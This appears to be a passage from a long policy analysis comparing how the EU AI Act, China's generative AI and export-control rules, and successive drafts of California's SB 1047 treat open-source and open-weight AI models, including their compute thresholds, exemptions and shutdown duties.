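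Castro calls the result a loophole, because a company can take an academic model with an open-source licence and put it to commercial use. The loophole is real but smaller than this suggests, because Recital 25 preserves the duty to comply for any system that reaches the market as a result of research. If a university trains a model for a study and publishes the weights, a manufacturer that builds it into a medical device still has to meet the high-risk requirements for the device. However, the manufacturer may lack documentation of the model from the university.

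### Article 2(12): open-source systems

Article 2(12) is the broadest exemption on paper. The Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or as systems that fall under Article 5 (banned practices) or Article 50 (disclosure and labelling duties, such as those for chatbots and generated images).

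The December wording excluded open-source systems that "are high-risk" from the exemption. The final version excludes systems that someone supplies "as high-risk AI systems". The change helps a developer who publishes a general tool that somebody else turns into software for screening job applicants, because the second person puts the high-risk system on the market.

Under a further limit that appears only in the preamble, components that a developer sells or otherwise monetises, including through paid technical support or the use of personal data, should not benefit from the open-source exemptions. As in Parliament's 2023 text, transactions between very small businesses do not count as monetisation. Castro notes that a company could lose the exemption by offering support contracts for software it gives away. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, finds that the Act's wording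 reflects a narrow interpretation of open source. The Commission has since issued guidelines on which models count as open.

The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" because of its exceptions. How much of the exemption remains depends on what duties the Act imposes on systems that are not banned, not high-risk and not covered by Article 50.

The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) of the Act as adopted lifted very few duties. Article 4 required providers and deployers (those who use a system professionally) to ensure that their staff understood AI, which has little effect on a volunteer project without staff. A provider whose system belongs to a listed high-risk area but poses no significant risk has to document that judgement and register the system in an EU database. An open-source provider could argue that Article 2(12) lifts these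 duties as well, because it does not supply the system as high-risk. Someone who publishes a program for sorting holiday photographs would have had practically no duties even without the exemption, though the certainty that the Act does not apply may be useful.

Amendments in 2026 further reduced the effect of Article 2(12) without changing its wording. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified registration and weakened the literacy duty, so that organisations need only take measures to support their staff's understanding. It also added two bans to Article 5, on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans apply to open-source systems because Article 5 is one of the exceptions to the Article 2(12) exemption.

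They make some allowance for open release. If a developer did not intend its system to produce such images, the system is banned only if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the developer has not taken reasonable safety measures. When people get around the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the preamble gives open-source releases as an example. A little further training is often enough to remove a model's safeguards. How much the ban requires of someone who publishes an image generator may depend on whether such training counts as a significant modification.

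Article 25(4) does more for open-source developers than Article 2(12), although it is less well known. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists it as one of the Act's four open-source exemptions. The article requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help they will give. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, carrying over Parliament's recital about helping companies downstream. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The developer of an open general-purpose model may therefore be exempt from the ordinary duty to document it for other companies, but still need a written agreement with a company that builds it into a high-risk product. The Act does not explain how that would work for a model with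 thousands of anonymous downloads.

### Articles 53(2) and 54(6): open-source general-purpose models

The exemption for models has two conditions. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and how to use it. Open Future observed that this goes well beyond what open-source licences normally require, and took it as a sign that the drafters knew that companies can label a model open while withholding most of it.

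A developer who meets both conditions is exempt from the two documentation duties in Article 53(1). Article 54(6), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also exempts open-source developers from the requirement that developers outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers to the authorities. The exemption addresses one of the joint paper's complaints, because a volunteer project below the systemic-risk threshold no longer has to find someone to keep its documentation for ten years.

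| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, 53(1)(a) | Lifted | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model, 53(1)(b) | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy, 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training data, 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperation with authorities, 53(3) | Applies | Applies |
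| EU representative for developers outside the EU, 54 | Lifted | Applies |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity, 55 | Does not apply to any model in this class | Applies |

### Why the copyright duties stay

In December 2022, Creative Commons argued in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* that copyright law should not limit training on protected works, and was glad that the draft Act did not interfere with this. By 2024, the only duties in Article 53(1) that still applied to open-source developers were the two on training data and copyright.

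Recital 104 of the Act gives the official reason, which is that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" used to train the model, or show how the developer complied with copyright law. An author who suspects that a developer trained on her novel cannot check by reading the model's weights.

The reasoning is sound for the training-data summary, and the open-source groups had supplied evidence for it themselves. Their paper describes how a reporter investigated Lensa, an app built on Stable Diffusion that produced sexualised pictures of women from ordinary portraits. The reporter could trace the problem to particular images because LAION had published the training dataset. Publishing the weights alone would not have made that possible. The paper also says that transparency is only meaningful if it covers where the data came from, what it contains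 and how the developer processed it.

The copyright policy requirement needs a different justification because it governs conduct. Developers must identify and respect the opt-outs that copyright owners can declare under the 2019 copyright directive. Publishing a model does not satisfy this duty, so openness is no reason to lift it. Openness may even make the duty more important, because the developer cannot recall copies of the model if an owner later proves that the training was unlawful.

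Recital 104 keeps the data and copyright duties for open models because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal enough about either. The legislators did not apply this test to the other duties. If they had, they would also have kept the duty to document tests and evaluations.

### Why systemic-risk models lose the exemption

According to Recital 104, a model's transparency and open-source licence are not a sufficient reason to exempt the developer of a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. Publication can at least partly replace documentation, but not testing the model or reducing its risks.

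Another recital, which Castro reprints, covers when developers must notify the AI Office. They have two weeks from when a model meets the systemic-risk criteria or from when they learn that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, they can often know this before training ends. According to the recital, early notice is especially important for models planned as open-source, since compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. The legislators responded to this difficulty by requiring early notice, without restricting publication itself.

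Hacker thought this far too lenient. In the statement of 10 December 2023, Hacker proposed minimum standards for open models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Hacker also proposed that developers offer highly capable models, such as those at 10^23 FLOP, only as hosted services and not publish their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can easily remove its safety layers and might then use it for malware or for chemical or biological terrorism.

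The mechanism is real, but the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is very hard to defend. The European Commission now uses that figure to decide whether a model that generates language or images counts as general-purpose. A ban starting there would have ended the open release of practically every general-purpose model in Europe, including many with no serious ability to help a terrorist. Castro, on the other side of the debate, objects that even 10^25 FLOP is arbitrary because no specific known risk begins there. Hacker's proposal for minimum standards at 10^24 FLOP is more moderate, and it would have covered the models behind the chatbots of the time, such as GPT-3.5. At 10^25 FLOP, Hacker could name only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two others. The companies behind GPT-4 and Gemini had not published their weights, so few, if any, open systemic-risk models existed when the negotiators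 agreed to withdraw the exemption from them.

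## China's exemption for models not offered to the public, 2023 to 2026

China adopted binding rules on generative AI while EU negotiators were still arguing over foundation models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, and the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August. The measures contain a broad exemption for developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, whatever the model's licence and whether or not the developer seeks a profit.

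### From the April draft to Article 2

The draft did not make clear whether it covered research. A widely circulated English translation of its Article 2 applied the rules to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" as well as to public services, so a laboratory that released nothing would still have had to comply. Sun and Zeng called this translation misleading in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. They read the Chinese text as covering developers only if they also served the public. But the draft did not define "the public", and Sun and Zeng asked whether it included a single company that licensed a tool for its own staff, and whether the rules covered an open-source model anyone could download.

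The final Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutions, industry associations and similar bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without providing such services to the public, according to the translation in the legal database AGORA (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Jia and Wang (2023) point out in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that the draft had no such clause. The list does not mention individuals, but someone experimenting at home hardly needs an exclusion, because the Measures only cover services to the public.

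If the circulated translation of the draft was accurate, the CAC gave up control over a whole field of research with this clause. If Sun and Zeng were right, the draft already contained that limit and the clause mostly confirmed it, although a laboratory could now cite explicit wording instead of arguing about grammar.

### Why the rules depend on a public service

The Measures mainly concern content. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbids output that incites subversion or separatism, among other things. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration of the algorithm, but only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The draft had required both for every service. According to Sun and Zeng, the main risk the CAC foresaw was people using the technology to manipulate public opinion by spreading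 sensitive or false information.

The exclusion fits the aim of limiting influence on public opinion, since a model that answers only its developer's staff can do little to sway the public. It makes less sense for other dangers. A model that can write malware is dangerous even if only ten people have access to it, but the exclusion in Article 2 applies regardless of a model's capability or training compute. China's ethics review rules for science, in force since December 2023, fill only part of this gap. They require extra expert review for research on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, which is again a concern about content.

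### A laboratory, a staff tool and a download

The Interim Measures do not apply to a university that trains a large language model and uses it only for its own experiments, whatever the model's size. A company developing a commercial chatbot is also exempt until it launches the product, because the clause does not restrict the purpose of the research. The EU's exemption for scientific models is stricter, since it requires research to be the model's sole purpose. Other Chinese laws, such as those on personal information and data security, still apply to the university and the company.

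A bank that uses a model to summarise contracts for its employees is also outside the Measures. If it puts the same model in its customer app, it becomes a provider of a public service and has to comply. The position of the firm that sold the bank the model is less clear, because Article 22 counts companies that offer generative AI through an API as providers. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports exempting both internal use and supply from one such organisation to another. This suggests that supplying a model to a single bank under contract is exempt, but offering an API that any member of the public can sign up for probably is not.

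The hardest case is a laboratory that only posts a model's weights for anyone in China to download, because the Measures do not specify whether this counts as providing a service. Article 22 refers to providing services "through programmable interfaces and other means", and a download could be one of the other means. The April draft supported this reading better, because its definition of a provider included those who "support others to themselves generate" content, which describes publishing weights quite well. The final version dropped those words.

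The duties in the final text also suggest that publishing weights is not by itself a service. A provider must sign agreements with registered users, keep the service stable, stop illegal output and act against users who break the law. Nobody can do these things for copies on other people's computers. The CAC seems more likely to have overlooked weights than to have meant to impose duties that no publisher could meet. However, a publisher could comply with the rules on training data, such as the requirement to use lawful sources, and the text does not prevent the CAC from enforcing only those rules.

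Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Measures for not distinguishing between open-source developers and those who offer an API. The paper calls it reasonable to ask volunteers for basic documentation, such as a description of the training data, but suggests that registration and continuing maintenance could be too much for hobbyists and students. The EU, by contrast, exempted most open-source developers from the duty to provide documentation.

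Anyone who uses downloaded weights to run a public service in China is clearly a provider. Sun and Zeng warned in their analysis of the draft that such a provider might be unable to comply, since open-source developers often do not fully disclose their training data and several contributors may have worked on a model. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final text requires only "effective measures" to improve it. Officials can still ask a provider to explain where the data came from.

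Under TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, companies that build a public service on someone else's foundation model should use one registered with the authorities. A developer that wants Chinese companies to adopt its weights therefore has a commercial reason to register, even if the Measures do not require it. Large developers such as DeepSeek also run public chat services, so they have to deal with the CAC anyway. The uncertainty over whether the Measures require registration matters most to universities and small laboratories that only publish their models.

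### Who asked for the exclusion

Sun and Zeng write that feedback from industry and legal experts "appears" to have played a role in several of the changes between the draft and the final text, based partly on public statements about the draft. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes affiliated with government bodies such as the industry ministry. They cite nothing that ties the exclusion in Article 2 to a particular company.

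The change to security assessments is easier to trace. Seven Chinese scholars proposed requiring assessments only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and Article 17 now contains this limit. The match doesn't prove that the scholars persuaded anyone, because companies also had an interest in a narrower rule.

Other ministries may have influenced the exclusion as much as outsiders did. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final Measures, including the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the ministries of education, science and industry. Several of them are responsible for promoting AI. The final text also added articles encouraging innovation and cited the law on scientific and technological progress as one of its legal bases. These ministries could be expected to want an exclusion for research and company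 use, though this is an inference from their responsibilities.

The public can compare the draft and final Measures but cannot see the discussions that took place between the two versions. Comments closed on 10 May 2023, the CAC approved a version internally on 23 May, and the final Measures appeared on 13 July. In the EU, by contrast, outsiders could see which institution had added a clause.

### The labelling rules of 2025

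In March 2025, the CAC and three other government bodies issued separate rules on labelling AI-generated content, and these took effect that September. They require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Their scope clause covers online service providers that fall under any of three earlier regulations, on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters media) and generative AI. It does not repeat the exclusion in Article 2.

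The exemption is narrower for labelling because, as Sun and Zeng note, the deep synthesis regulation applies whether a service's customers are individuals, businesses or the public. An online image generator that sells only to advertising agencies may therefore be exempt from the Interim Measures but still have to label its pictures. A program that a company runs on its own machines for its own staff is probably not an online information service, so neither set of rules would apply.

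For open-weight models, the duty falls on whoever runs the service, not on someone who generates pictures at home. The rules partly make up for this by requiring platforms that distribute content to check for the metadata and add a warning to anything they suspect AI made.

### Scholars' proposals

None of these rules is a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put such a law in its legislative plan in June 2023, and researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a Model Law that summer. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, stress that the Model Law came from the academy's own research and that neither the legislature nor the State Council commissioned it.

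The Model Law would have changed the exemption. According to Sun and Zeng, its scope does not appear to be limited to services for the public, so a laboratory's internal model could fall under it. It would also require a licence for AI on a "negative list" of high-risk applications. A 2024 version would reduce or remove the legal liability of people who release AI free of charge as open source, if they take certain precautions. This is closer to the European approach of regulating models generally, with allowances for open ones.

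More recent proposals would restrict open release itself. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, the law professor Chen Bing suggested three tiers of rules. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file with the regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers normally could not open-source core technology that affects national security. The EU AI Act has no equivalent of this last tier.

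Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model whose published weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The weapons criterion addresses a danger that the Interim Measures do not cover. The vulnerabilities criterion is far too broad, because almost any good programming model can find some flaws in software.

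### Government support for open weights, and its limits

The government's own documents from 2025 were much milder. China's cybersecurity standards committee released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The framework notes that defects in an open-source model can spread to the models built on it, but it is only guidance. The following month, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, provides for research support and better monitoring of risks but does not mention open-source models.

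At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) cautions against treating this as a settled commitment, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* adds that China could ban publishing weights and still encourage "open source", because officials also use the Chinese term for things like chip designs.

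China has strong reasons to keep allowing open release. Cheung and Wang explain that it lets outside developers improve Chinese models while US export controls limit the supply of chips, and helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can also run the models offline without depending on a foreign company.

The arguments that this is safe are weaker. An engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the best models on a scale that would threaten national security. That may be true of mass surveillance or propaganda, but a group looking for help with one cyberattack needs far less computing power and can rent it. Webster reports a different argument, that Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, so the Americans will probably run into new dangers first and China can still stop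 a release. This depends on the danger becoming apparent within six months, before the weights are public.

In July 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*). Two of the unnamed sources said the talks covered both open and closed models, and that the limits might apply only to future models.

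### The export-control draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that companies had to start registering certain transfers that day, before the ministries had settled the final rules. The public could comment until 15 November.

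The draft contains two exemptions for open source. The first is a scope exemption, under which the controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. The second would give an automatic licence to a company that wants to open-source a listed technology for the first time. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describe this licence as permission to export practically as soon as the company reports the export. The company would still have to tell the government before the release, which the Interim Measures do not clearly require.

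The export draft reverses the Interim Measures' treatment of hosting and publishing. The Measures plainly cover a public chatbot but may not cover a downloadable model. The export draft does not cover foreign customers' use of a restricted model through an API, website or app, because the commerce ministry's test is whether the technology itself moves abroad. Publishing the weights does move it abroad, so the draft covers publication, although it makes publishing easy.

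An automatic licence can hardly help with a technology on the prohibited list, which would include the AI-driven generation of malicious code. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the rules would also ban the export of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. An export ban would in effect ban open release, since a developer cannot keep foreigners from obtaining weights that anyone may download. But a model's training data is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. A model trained entirely on public scientific papers might contain more knowledge about pathogens than one trained on confidential government records.

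The first reported registrations came six days after the proposal. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this.

DeepSeek has since set stricter conditions for itself. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. Before it publishes weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest one already available for download and with the leading closed models. The comparison makes sense because publishing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available. But each release raises the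 baseline for the next comparison, so a series of small steps could lead DeepSeek to publish a model it would have refused to release in a single step.

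## The drafts of California's SB 1047, February to September 2024

On 7 February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. The bill did not exempt open-source models or noncommercial developers, but it imposed duties only on developers of very large models and on those who retrained another developer's model on a very large scale. Much of the dispute over open models concerned where to set these thresholds and what duties the original developer still had once other people had copies of the weights.

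### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), regulated "covered models" to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person.

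Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer's tests accounted for changes people might later make to the model. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

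The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the market cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty could reach $10 million, in addition to any damages.

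### The February draft

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It set no minimum cost. Because training methods improve, a much smaller and cheaper model might have matched that performance a few years later and fallen under the bill.

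A derivative model was "a modified or unmodified copy" of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model was not a derivative, so the amount of retraining made no difference. The main duties applied to developers of covered models that were not derivatives. *Q and A on proposed SB 1047*, an early commentary, therefore treats the safety question as Meta's when someone starts from a 400-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

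The draft favored people who modify models over companies that publish them. Unless the original developer could show that its model was harmless, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent anyone from causing a critical harm with the model or a derivative of it, or from using the model to create a harmful derivative. The draft set no point at which responsibility passed to another company that retrained the model, even if that company spent more on retraining than the original training had cost.

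The shutdown clause was just as broad. It defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The draft did not limit "person" to the developer, so the clause, read literally, required a developer to be able to stop copies on other people's computers, which nobody can do once the weights are public. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, called the required capability a "kill switch".

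### An exemption for harmless models

A developer could avoid most of these duties, including the shutdown duty, by making a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, even after outside experts modified the model to bring that capability out. In an April version, the California Legislature renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made the determination optional. The exemption depended on what a model could do, and open developers could use it on the same terms as everyone else.

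The exemption was removed in June. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer had to judge a model's capabilities before training it, but could not test the model until it existed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, reprints this complaint and adds that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

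The Chamber's complaint was fair about the determination made before training. But the bill also let a developer test a finished model and claim the exemption then, and the committee could have kept that option. With both removed, the bill required the full set of audits and reports even from a developer who wanted to publish a large but harmless model.

The bill had one small provision for noncommercial work. By March it required companies that rented out computing clusters to publish uniform prices, but let them offer free or cheaper access to academic institutions and for noncommercial research. Wiener removed the pricing rule in August, and the exception with it.

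### June: a cost floor and a 25% line

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024). On 5 June, after the bill moved to the Assembly, the California Legislature published a version that changed all three definitions.

It dropped the performance test for covered models and added a cost floor. A model now had to use more than 10^26 FLOP, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Both conditions had to hold, so their effect depended on the price of compute. Suppose 10^18 FLOP costs $1. Then

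10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^18 × $1 = $100 million

and the two thresholds coincide. If the price falls to 50 cents, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs only $50 million, and a model has to use more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill covers it. If the price is $2, the same run costs $200 million, and the compute threshold alone decides. The cost floor therefore excluded more models as computing got cheaper, though annual adjustments for inflation would also have raised the dollar figure.

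This was a large exclusion for open developers. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the compute threshold. The bill would not have covered a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, regardless of its cost.

The June text also set the first compute threshold for derivatives. A model no longer counted as a derivative if it was fine-tuned with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold was 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Downstream developers needed the original figure to apply this test, so the bill required developers who allowed fine-tuning to supply enough information to calculate the threshold. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi paraphrased this requirement as "tell us how many flops you trained on, so we can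 divide by four".

The shutdown duty now covered only computers held by the original developer or by a company operating a computing cluster. It also excluded models supplied under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. An ordinary open-source licence fits that description, since everyone gets it on the same terms. But the clause did not mention open source, and the Chamber of Commerce called it unnecessarily difficult to interpret.

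### July: 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed amount of compute. Under the bill's 3 July version, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model created a new covered model and became its developer. Fine-tuning with less compute produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to account for the derivative's risks.

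A fixed threshold is easier to apply because the downstream developer only has to count its own compute. It also shifts responsibility to that developer sooner when the original model is very large. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the 25% rule would have kept the original developer responsible until retraining reached 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than eight times the new threshold.

The committee doubted its own threshold, noting that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's training had used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The original developer would therefore have to guarantee the safety of every version between a tiny adjustment and retraining with almost a third of the minimum compute for a covered model. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this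 is possible". Its remedy was to let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, revise the compute thresholds from 2027, though not the $100 million floor.

If the threshold for transferring responsibility to whoever modified a model had been lower, at a few hundred thousand tokens of fine-tuning, a hobbyist who adapted a model to write poetry might have had to commission an annual audit. Anyone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards would have been unlikely to write a safety protocol first. The original developer is easier to find and is the only party that can act before the weights are public.

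The July text replaced the licence clause on shutdown with a list: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The second item was not limited to models the developer controlled. Since the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, a downloaded copy was probably exempt anyway, but a cautious lawyer could have read the text differently.

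### August: $10 million

On 15 August, Wiener announced amendments to the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presented them partly as protection for open source. Calvin wrote that anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model would have no obligations, and that no agency could change that figure. People would not have to count the compute that earlier modifiers had used. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to deal with groups that split a large run to stay below the threshold.

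The final text kept a compute threshold for fine-tuning and added a cost threshold, so fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. If 10^18 FLOP still costs $1, using that much compute to fine-tune a covered model with published weights would cost $30 million.

A startup that spends $2 million on retraining the model, enough for 2 × 10^24 FLOP, is below both the compute and cost thresholds and has no duties as a developer. Even if $2 million bought fifty times as much compute, the startup would still have no such duties because its spending would be below the cost threshold.

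Another company spends $12 million at $1 per 10^18 FLOP, which buys 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It has spent more than $10 million but used less than half the compute required, so it has no developer's duties either. For the same $12 million to buy the required 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the price would have to fall to 40 cents or less. At $1, a company would have to spend $30 million before the duties applied. Calvin's overview mentions only the $10 million, which makes the threshold look lower than it was.

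The original developer was meant to remain responsible in both cases, but the drafting was faulty. The final definition of a derivative includes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Taken literally, this covers the $12 million version but not the $2 million version, unless someone combines the latter with other software. That reading would have excluded cheap retraining, which is how people usually remove safeguards. This was almost certainly a mistake, since the July text had included every copy below the compute limit. A court could have worked around it, because the bill still required developers to test for later modifications and courts to interpret it liberally.

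The definition of shutdown now covered only training, covered models "controlled by a developer" and derivatives that the developer controlled. It clearly excluded copies on other people's machines. Some of those copies could still be shut down, however, because a company renting out a very large computing cluster had to be able to cut off the resources of a customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, including resources used to run models.

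| Version | Covered model | When retraining creates a new model with its own developer | Copies subject to the original developer's shutdown duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Never | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Above 25% of the original compute | Those the developer holds, except under standard public licences |
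| 3 July | Same | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controls |
| Final text | Same | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if it costs more than $10 million | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

The California Legislature's list of versions shows ten rounds of amendments, the last on 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate approved the amended text the next day.

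### A seat for the open-source community

The February draft defined an open-source model as one that is freely available and may be freely modified and redistributed. No exemption depended on this definition, which applied to the work of an advisory committee on open-source AI. The committee was to write testing guidelines for harmless models and consider incentives, such as tax credits, for developers below the thresholds.

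In June, the Assembly committee added a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the proposed regulator, with one seat for "a member of the open-source community". The August amendments dropped the regulator, gave its main tasks to the state's Government Operations Agency and enlarged the board to nine members, keeping the open-source seat. The governor would appoint that member, subject to Senate confirmation, and the member could have no financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

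The seat carried some influence because the board had to approve the agency's regulations, including any new compute thresholds, but it was only one of nine votes. The final text no longer defined open source, so a governor could have appointed a volunteer programmer or a professor who studies open models.

### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate Judiciary Committee also listed labour organisations and "a host of tech companies" among the bill's early supporters. Supporters mainly argued that the bill turned existing promises into law. Senator Wiener noted in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the largest developers had already committed to similar safety tests at the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

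Academics were divided. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it.

Meta, the most prominent American publisher of open-weight models, opposed the bill. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes a letter from Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, warning that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz likewise said in an open letter that the bill would stifle open-source AI. On 1 July, Wiener accused the firm and the startup incubator Y Combinator of making "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the United States' lead in technology.

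The open-source organisations were more conciliatory. In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's general aims and its plan for a public computing cluster, but asked for substantial changes. They wanted a clearer standard than "reasonable assurance", which the July text defined only as not meaning certainty. They also asked for regular updates to the thresholds, so that the rules would not spread to startups and universities as computing got cheaper.

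A week later, Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American negligence law. This partly met the three groups' request, though the timing alone does not show that their letter caused the change. The July text had already required annual updates to the definition of a covered model, starting by 2027. The final text kept that requirement and also required the agency to consider input from the open-source community.

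They also asked for a broader definition of open source that would include models released with restrictions on use. This change would not have exempted anyone from the bill's duties, which did not depend on the definition.

The main critic in Congress was Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she called the science of AI testing too immature to support the bill. She also cited a federal report from the previous month that had recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them at that time.

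### Would the bill have ended open release?

Lofgren predicted that developers would "stop releasing open-source models", because the bill would make them liable when others misused their technology. Startups shared this worry. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents feared that companies like Meta would close their models and leave nothing for businesses that could not afford to train their own.

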